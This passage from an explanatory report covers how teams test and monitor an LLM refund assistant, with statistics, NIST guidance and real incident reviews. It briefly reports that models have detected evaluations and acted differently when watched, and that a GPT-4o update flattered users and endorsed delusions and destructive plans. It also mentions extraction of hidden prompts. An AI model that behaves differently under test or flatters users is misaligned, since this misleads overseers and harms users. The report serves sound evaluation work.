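The method also raises false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 failures by hand and found that about 62% were real. False alarms often arose because the change had altered the meaning of the input, as when an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. This mismatch didn't occur in a task with only three possible answers, which is another reason for the airline to have its assistant return rulings in fixed fields. Random variation mattered less than one might expect, since 62% of the failed tests failed in at least six of ten runs when Cho and colleagues repeated them.

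Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations of their own, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and track the failure rate. Tracking the rate makes false alarms less of a problem. If 5% of tests always fail when nothing is wrong, a jump to 12% after a prompt change is still worth investigating. But teams usually have to devise the relations by hand, and Ma and colleagues consider the method hard to extend to long sequences of tool calls or to applications that remember earlier conversations.

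### Reference cases and regression runs

To catch the €80 fee, the airline needs a *reference set*, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. The airline could take 200 past requests, have refund staff agree on the right ruling for each, and store the rulings with the property checks that every answer must pass.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of tests covering the application's main tasks and failures the team has already seen. The team reruns the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or how the search step ranks documents, and after any major update to the documents. It then compares the results with the previous ones, looking for new factual errors or weaker refusals and ignoring differences in wording.

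Even a small change to a prompt may need a full test run. *AI Assurance* argues that a prompt specifies behaviour, and that a new model may interpret it differently. One customer question can pass through separate prompts that run a safety check, sort the request, rewrite it for the search, write the answer and format it. A team that moves to a new model has to recheck all five prompts and should treat the move as a release. It will have to do this fairly often, because providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general availability.

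Yang and colleagues tested updates within two model families and found that 22.9% of the cases they compared got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that an update can raise average accuracy while making individual cases worse, and that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicts which ones. Suppose the assistant gets 180 of the 200 reference cases right with the old model and 186 with the new one. The update may have fixed six cases and broken none, or fixed twelve and broken six. If the six broken cases all involve a death in the family, the airline will want to know before it switches, so the team should compare the runs case by case.

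*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. The team runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until they all pass. It then runs separate regression tests based on its current workload. If any fail, it extends the first set and starts again. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. The regression tests matter because a team that rewrites prompts until a set of tests passes may end up with prompts that suit only those tests.

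### A release gate in use

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a release gate that ran for four weeks on a marketing assistant before its public launch. Each time a developer merged new code, the gate put a bank of questions to the assistant and calculated five measures:

| Measure | Required | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases completed without a detected problem | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
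| Context kept across several turns | at least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers with a source, where one is needed | at least 80% | 50–100% |

If a build (a version of the application that is ready to test) met all five marks, the gate promoted it. If any measure fell below 70% of its mark, the gate rejected the build. It would hold anything in between for an engineer's decision. Over the 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and held none.

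The two rejections came in the first two runs. In both, the assistant completed every test case, but only half of the answers that needed a source had one. A gate with a single pass rate and the team's ordinary code tests would each have let these builds through. This is the best evidence in the study for using several measures. However, both rejections involved the same kind of fault, which never came back at that level, and the study doesn't independently show that either build would have harmed users.

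Maiorano also had two people judge 60 of the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on 67% of the answers and the other on 63%. After correction for chance, the first judge's agreement was slight and the second's was nil. Agreement was low partly because 16 of the 20 answers the gate had failed were too slow, which the judges couldn't see from the text. But a model judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features. The gate seems better at catching slow or unsourced answers than false ones. The study has one author and covers one system, so another team would have to set its own thresholds.

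The airline certainly would. If customers' questions resembled the test cases, a success rate of 80% would mean 4,000 bad answers a day. An overall rate can also hide complete failure on a small group of cases. If 10 of the 200 reference cases concern a death in the family, the assistant could get all 10 wrong and still score 95%. The airline could separately require the assistant to get every case like these right.

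The question bank grew from 59 to 133 cases during the study, and the success rate gradually fell. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, but it's hard to be sure without a fixed set of questions to compare against. A team can avoid this uncertainty by reporting results for the original cases separately as it adds new ones.

### What fixed cases leave out

Critics object that customers ask questions outside the 200 in the test set. Ma and colleagues, who want to keep many of the old methods, concede much of this. No test set can cover everything that real users type, and one that tries to is expensive and soon out of date. Passing all 200 cases shows that the assistant can handle those cases, but it doesn't give an error rate for the day's 20,000 conversations, because the team chose the cases and may have tuned its prompts to pass them.

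Teams also tend to write the kinds of tests they already know. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. Of these, 87% had conventional tests, but only 5% had tests in which someone tries to manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. The study did not assess the quality of the tests.

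The methods can miss most bugs, even ordinary ones. Xiong and colleagues tried their tool on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. It found 43, even though they had specified which functions or classes to test. The best general-purpose tools they compared it with found two.

Defenders reply that regression tests are only meant to show whether a change broke something that used to work. Asking the same questions every time helps with this, because a difference in the results is then more likely to come from the change. The tests are also quick and cheap. A typical run of Maiorano's gate took about seven minutes, and each extra case added about six seconds. Xiong and colleagues spent $1.80 in model fees for each old bug they found. A team can run such tests after every edit to a prompt, which would hardly be practical with a panel of refund experts.

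The set can also protect the unstated requirements that Yang and colleagues found most at risk when a model changes. The airline can test for some of these requirements instead of adding them all to an already long prompt. For example, if the assistant has always mentioned vouchers only when customers ask, a reference case can record that behavior, and the team will see if the next model starts offering vouchers to customers who want refunds.

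## The view that generative AI must be measured statistically

A fixed set of reference cases can't show how often the refund assistant will be wrong with real customers. People who treat testing as measurement want to estimate that rate, with a margin of uncertainty. They see each answer as one sample from the range of answers the assistant could give, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence about the range.

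### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every candidate token, and the software around it picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At high temperatures, the software often picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one, so the same question should get the same answer each time.

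In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

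The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed only controls the deliberate randomness.

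Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how a tiny rounding difference can change the text a model produces. At one point in an answer, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged. Rounding hardly matters when one token is almost certain, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant effects for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

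Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one model's answers to a maths test were not the same across all the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and time, the share was 2.2%. Many of these differences didn't affect the score, and the model's accuracy on that test had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about one percentage point. On a test with 30 problems, the standard deviation was nine percentage points, partly because each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

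Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. But the airline rents its model, so its provider would have to offer this option, and even then the assistant could give the same wrong answer every time.

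The variation between runs is large enough to mislead people who compare systems. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks, using three models and two versions of the software around them. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run, while published improvements are often two or three points.

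Results on individual tasks can vary much more between runs than the overall score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent under identical conditions. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, even though 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

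### What rewording does

Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording test questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. However, it tested two small models that are well behind current ones.

Better evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two tests simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They wrote five rewordings of each task and divided the accuracy on the rewordings by the accuracy on the original, capping the ratio at 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists ratios from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an assistant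 that handles 80% of requests in the tester's wording would handle about 61% in other people's. The newest models were modestly better. Surprisingly, most of the agents handled failed tool calls and other technical faults well, so rewording a request could reduce accuracy more than a technical fault.

Rewording instructions doesn't always matter. *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded a forecasting system's instructions for using tools and found that accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points, in no consistent direction. Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation between identical runs of coding agents.

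### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose the airline draws 300 questions at random from those that customers really ask, puts each to the assistant once, and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

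(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

The airline can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A method with 95% confidence sets this limit too low at most one time in 20. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases. But at 20,000 conversations a day, with one question each, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 wrong answers a day.

At the earlier rate of one wrong answer in 200 (0.5%, or 100 a day), the assistant has a 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, chance of completing 300 cases without an error. A release gate requiring a perfect score on 300 cases would therefore still pass more than one in five such assistants.

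| Cases, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Wrong answers a day at that rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | close to 0 |

Singapore's starter kit suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. That is enough to find common faults but not to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

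The pilot report from the AI Verify Foundation gets this arithmetic wrong in one place. The 10,000 cases per risk that Guardrails AI considers necessary come from a guest article by one of its co-founders, who gives this as the number needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is

ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. The article concludes that blind brute-force testing is impractical, and the corrected figure strengthens that conclusion.

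A tester who knows which kind of conversation is likely to fail needs far fewer cases. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.01% of all conversations, every failure occurs in a conversation about a death in the family, and such conversations make up 1% of the total. The failure rate within that group is then 1%, and 300 cases drawn from it have a 95% chance of including a failure. This method only works if someone already suspects that group.

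If the test does find failures, the airline needs a range around the observed rate. Anthropic's advice on evaluation statistics gives the usual formula for a 95% interval: the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of cases.) This works well for large samples and scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%. For three wrong answers in 300, it gives a failure rate between −0.1%, which is impossible, and 2.1%. An exact calculation gives roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, so the simple formula also understates the highest plausible failure rate.

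### Right once and right every time

An assistant that is right 95% of the time has only about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of answering eight customer questions, or completing an eight-step task, without a mistake.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. *pass@k* suits a programmer who can try several solutions and discard the bad ones. An airline customer asking for a refund gets one answer and may not know it is wrong, so the airline should care about *pass^k*. The two measures can differ widely. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and scheduling problems, one agent was run three times with the same setup and solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once, but only 14 all three times.

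The 66% figure assumes that every question has the same 95% chance of a right answer. Another assistant could always get 95% of questions right and always get the other 5% wrong. It would have the same average, but it would answer 95% of questions correctly all eight times the airline asked them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this difference matters more than the average suggests, because a team can find and repair consistent failures, or send those questions to staff. Random failures are much harder to plan for.

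Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each of *T* tasks five times. If *p̂ₜ* is the share of successful runs on task *t*, then

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds on all five attempts or fails all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87, and the researchers found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a lot. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, since the least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of its tasks but still scored 0.80, presumably because it failed consistently.

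### Comparing two versions

In the earlier example, the old version of the assistant got 180 of the 200 reference cases right, and the new one got 186. The scores are 90% plus or minus 4.2 points and 93% plus or minus 3.5 points. The three-point difference has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the new version could be worse.

That calculation is meant for runs on different questions. Both versions answered the same questions, so the airline can instead make a *paired comparison*, which counts only the cases where the results differ. If the update fixed six cases and broke none, the chance of such a one-sided split between two equally good versions is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If it fixed twelve and broke six, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 24%. Both results are a net gain of six cases, but only the first is good evidence that the update improved answers to this kind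 of question.

Run-to-run variation can still make the comparison misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that beat another by 0.054 on a family of tasks in a single run, including an advantage of 0.300 on one task. Nobody had repeated the runs, so it was unclear whether the lead would last. The airline can check for this by running the old version twice and counting how many cases change. If ten change, it should average several runs of each version before drawing strong conclusions from eighteen changes.

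Small improvements take a lot of runs to confirm. Testers estimate the number beforehand with a *power analysis*, which calculates how much data a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a gain of two points on their 500 programming tasks takes about nine runs to detect, and a gain of one point about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

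### Near-duplicate cases

If a team that needs 300 test cases has a model write ten versions of each of 30 situations, each set of ten will carry little more information than a single question. The assistant will probably pass all ten questions about infants or fail all ten, depending on whether it applies the rule for infants correctly.

Statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*:

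effective cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all pass or all fail). With 300 cases in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective number of cases is about 55, and a run with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 5% instead of 1%. With a *ρ* of 1, the airline effectively has only 30 cases and a limit of 9.5%. Anthropic recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error to allow for related questions. Reworded copies are still useful for metamorphic tests, which check whether the wording changes the ruling.

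### What NIST recommends

The US standards institute NIST published two documents on these problems in early 2026. One of them, AI 800-2, is a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations for deployers and outside testers as well as developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the guide's three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It describes benchmarks as well suited to structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less suited to subjective tasks or those that involve people. By that standard, a benchmark would be a better test of refund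 amounts than of the tone of a reply to a bereaved customer.

The draft treats the number of runs per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their comment, the Princeton researchers welcomed the draft but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts and simulated faults. The draft's position seems more practical for a small team, at least until the team knows how much its results vary.

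NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that an accuracy figure can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because the test includes only some of them. When NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks, it found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The airline needs benchmark accuracy to learn whether an update did better on its 200 reference cases, and generalized accuracy to estimate how well it will do in tomorrow's 20,000 conversations.

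NIST also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, a technique that other fields have long used. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the results:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

This often gives narrower margins of error than a plain average. It can also help find wrong reference answers, since a question that seems unexpectedly hard may have one. But it requires more assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed across questions, and the evaluator has to check them.

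The same technique separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%. In one set, which used small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. In the other, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the uncertainty in the average is

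variance = (between-question variance ÷ *n*) + (within-question variance ÷ *nK*)

Repeating the questions reduces only the variance between answers to the same question. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the two kinds of variance are equal, asking 200 questions once each gives a margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points. Asking each question five times reduces the margin to 2.3 points. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.4 points with the same number of answers to score, but refund staff would have to rule on 800 more cases.

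### Where the numbers mislead

All of these calculations depend on a sample that resembles real use. Before launch, the airline has no conversations with the assistant to sample from, only emails and calls to its staff. Suppose its 300 test cases leave out questions from travel agents, which make up 10% of real conversations. If the assistant passes every case, the airline can put an upper limit on the failure rate for the other 90%, but the assistant could still be getting a fifth of the travel agents' questions wrong, which would be 400 wrong answers a day.

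NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that testers match the format, style and difficulty of real requests as far as is practical. The guidance comes from a network of government AI institutes and builds on AI 800-2. It also recommends varying the test items and checking automated scores against human judgement, since a margin of error doesn't include the grader's mistakes.

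Nor does it include mistakes in the reference answers. The airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used originally had 50 tasks. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of them, so the researchers kept only the other 26, and measured accuracy improved significantly. Running the original version more times would have made the estimate more precise without correcting for those errors.

Critics also object that an average can hide a rare disaster. A refund that is €5 too low and a reply that reveals another customer's booking both count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a separate safety score:

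safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

They set the severity at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. This is better than counting failures, but the score is still an average, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of conversations gets the same score, 0.99, as one with serious violations in 1%. For a related reason, the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and advise treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. On the airline test, serious violations were rare among the best models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

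For the most serious failures, the tolerable rate may be too low for any sample to confirm. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean cases, showing that a system met this target would take three billion hours without a failure. The airline can't get that level of assurance about the privacy of customers' bookings from sampling, but it can program the booking tool to return only the logged-in customer's records, whatever query the model generates, and check this with an ordinary software test.

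## The view that only monitoring in use shows how a system performs

Before launch, the airline can only guess what customers will ask the refund assistant, but once it is live, the team can learn from 20,000 real conversations a day. People who prioritize monitoring would spend most of the budget reviewing those conversations, because they doubt that a test before launch can reproduce the airline's customers or circumstances.

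Customers are hard to reproduce in a test because they adapt to the assistant. If it makes an exception for someone who mentions a funeral, and that customer posts the wording online, hundreds of people may be using the same wording a week later. The team couldn't have found these messages in old emails, because nobody wrote them until the assistant existed.

Conditions also change after testing. On the day of a strike, questions about cancelled flights might rise from a tenth of conversations to most of them. The airline may introduce a new fare, another department may edit a policy page, and the developer may update the model without telling anyone. A test measures the assistant only with the pages and model it had at the time.

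Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues cite cases of models that detected an evaluation, so good behaviour in a test may not always carry over to use.

### What NIST found

NIST published that report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the material from the papers and workshops into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund assistant.

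| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | What the airline could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Share of rulings that refund staff find wrong |
| Operational | The service stays available and consistent | Response times, failed booking lookups |
| Human factors | People understand the system and get good results from it | Customers who give up or ask for a person |
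| Security | The system resists attacks and misuse | Attempts to see another customer's booking |
| Compliance | The system follows laws, standards and policies | Replies that contradict passenger-rights rules |
| Large-scale impacts | The system's wider effects on people are good | Groups of customers whom the assistant refuses more often |

The experts agreed that monitoring was necessary but had few established methods for it. They lacked trusted standards for what to measure and often had no baseline to compare a live system with. They also lacked ground truth, because the correct answer for a live case often arrives late, costs a lot to obtain, or never arrives. Some asked what to do after finding an anomaly. Others asked how often to monitor, and one wondered, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the findings, describes AI monitoring as a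 vast and fragmented field.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people use these systems. One expert wanted a way to document "interpretive drift", which is how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. The customers with the funeral story are changing their behaviour in this way.

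The report records opinions and problems but doesn't compare monitoring methods. Its literature review stopped at June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

### From a conversation to a repair

A monitoring system should give the airline several chances to find a conversation like the earlier one about an infant's refund, in which the assistant quoted the adult policy.

Monitoring starts with a trace of every conversation, in which the application stores the customer's messages, the search query, the passages it found, the complete prompt, each tool call, any filter decisions, and the reply. It should also store the versions of the model, the instructions and the policy pages, or the team can't connect a rise in failures with a particular change. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across a system. The airline's chat window, search index and booking tool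 may each keep their own log, so they all need to record the same conversation number.

Many of the property checks from the software tests can then run on all 20,000 conversations, and a model judge can grade the other properties if its grades are reliable. Some of these checks can run before the customer sees the reply, so the application can hold back a bad reply. They might all miss the infant case, because the assistant quoted a real policy accurately.

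Refund staff might catch it by reading a random sample of conversations each day, deciding whether each ruling was right, and marking the first step that went wrong. It helps if they don't know the results of the automatic checks, and if two of them sometimes judge the same conversation so the team can see how often they disagree.

Customers and other staff also provide signals. The most useful is probably an *overruled answer*. If the assistant refuses a refund and a member of staff later grants it, the airline gets an expert's verdict without paying for an extra review. But this only happens when someone appeals, and a customer who has received too much money probably won't. Surveys have a similar weakness. Experts at the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up questions, and those who answered to be mainly unhappy.

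The team can use these signals to choose which conversations to read. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of conversations, customers ask for a human agent in 5%, and half of the failures occur in conversations where the customer asks for an agent. Staff who read 50 of these conversations will find about ten failures, whereas they would find about one in 50 conversations chosen at random. Reading the conversations with requests for an agent is therefore better for finding faults to fix, but the airline still needs the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

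The team also sets *alerts*, which notify a named person when a measure crosses a threshold. That person may decide on a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. The airline can do this only if it has kept the old instructions and documents and the developer still offers the old model. Otherwise, it may have to send the affected questions to staff. Rollback doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong answer, but the team can search the traces for everyone who asked about an infant and write to them.

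Finally, the infant conversation, with the customer's personal details removed, becomes a reference case that every later version has to pass. Monitoring thus supplies the software tests with cases that nobody thought of before launch.

When failures rise, rerunning the 200 reference cases every night helps the team work out whether drift is responsible and where it comes from. If the assistant does worse on the same questions and nobody at the airline has changed anything, the developer may have updated the model. If it does as well as before, the customers' questions may have changed. But reference cases can go out of date. If the airline raises its fee from €50 to €60 and nobody updates the policy pages or the cases, the assistant will pass every test and quote the wrong refund to customers.

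### Four failures a day or eight

At a failure rate of 2%, staff who review 200 random conversations a day will find about four failures on an average day. If an update doubles the rate, they will find about eight. But the count varies by chance. Staff would find eight or more failures on about one day in 20 at the old rate, and four or fewer on about one day in ten at the new rate.

To tell the two rates apart reliably, the team needs more than a day of reviews. The usual formula for the number of reviews, both before the change and after it, is

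*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 4%, *n* is about 1,140. At 200 reviews a day, collecting that many takes six days before the change and six days after. In the six days after the change, the higher rate adds 400 failures a day, or 2,400 in total.

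The team can act sooner if it accepts more false alarms. An alert set at eight failures a day has about a 55% chance of going off on the first day after the failure rate doubles, and about an 80% chance of going off within the first two days. It would also go off about once every 20 days when nothing was wrong. That rate of false alarms seems acceptable if the team responds to an alert by reading more conversations, but not if the alert triggers an automatic rollback.

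Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 2% to 2.8% would require about 5,700 reviews on each side, or 29 days.

Measures that cover every conversation reveal changes sooner. If 1,000 customers a day normally ask for a human agent, chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 31, so 1,100 requests would stand out immediately. But the cause might be a strike rather than the assistant. The count can also miss wrong answers that customers believe, because those customers have no reason to ask for an agent.

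### Releasing a change to a few customers

In a *staged release*, the team gives a new version to a small share of users, called the *canary* group, and increases the share in steps, with a check before each one. The airline could start with 2% of conversations, or 400 a day. If the new version raised the failure rate from 2% to 4%, it would cause 48 extra failures over six days, compared with 2,400 if it handled every conversation. Staff would detect the problem just as quickly, because they could still review 200 of the new version's conversations a day.

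They should also review 200 a day from customers who still have the old version. Running both versions in the same week gives a better comparison than using earlier reviews, because both face the same events, whereas a strike or a sale might have changed the questions since the earlier reviews. Assigning customers to the versions at random and comparing the results is called *A/B testing*.

The airline can learn something about a new version before customers see it by running a *shadow deployment*. Both versions receive the same messages, but customers see only the old version's replies. Code compares the two versions' rulings. If they differ in 2% of conversations, staff have 400 disagreements to read from one day of traffic, though they won't see cases that both versions got wrong. The airline has to pay for two models during the test. The team also has to stop the hidden version from taking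 real actions, or the airline could end up with two refund claims for one ticket.

Shadow deployment is weaker for long conversations. A customer's second message responds to the old version's first reply, and may not make sense as a response to the new version's reply. The team also can't find out whether customers understand or believe the new replies until it shows those replies to someone.

### OpenAI's over-flattering update

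In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Users had found the model too agreeable, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea users put to it and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on the update before its release. Tests covered maths, coding, chat, personality and safety, and in-house experts talked to the model. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test. Most results looked good, but some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

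The A/B test is a problem for advocates of monitoring, because it involved real people asking real questions and still gave a misleading result. It used measures such as approval and usage, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which it believes contributed to the problem. The airline could make a similar mistake if it monitored only satisfaction scores. An assistant that promised everyone a full refund would score very well until customers realized they weren't getting the money.

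Monitoring after the full release worked better. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching usage and feedback. By Sunday, the problem was clear. That night, the company changed the model's system instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but many people had already used the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at that time.

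OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so outsiders had to look for the cause themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback to compare them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that the company's published specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy, but OpenAI had not made meeting that requirement a condition of release.

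The company has since said that it will add sycophancy tests, announce updates, including subtle ones, and let behaviour problems block a launch even if the metrics look good.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's case involved no new model. The faults were in the servers and code that run its Claude models, which is why fixing the model version wouldn't have protected a deployer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes them:

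| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers, mainly from the model Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in program code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in the step that selects the next token | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 4 to 12 September |

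The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected more severely because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

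Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases all missed these faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could annoy users without lowering test scores much. The token fault also came and went depending on which operations had run just before and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A workaround had hidden it from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

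Users noticed earlier and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August there were enough complaints that the company opened an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company declared the matter resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. Its fix for the routing fault was still being rolled out to customers who use Claude through Amazon.

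A deployer would have been even less likely to notice. If the airline had used Sonnet 4 and every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, its staff would have needed about 29 days of reviews to detect the fault at its original rate. A nightly run of 200 reference cases would have hit the fault once or twice, which would have looked like ordinary variation.

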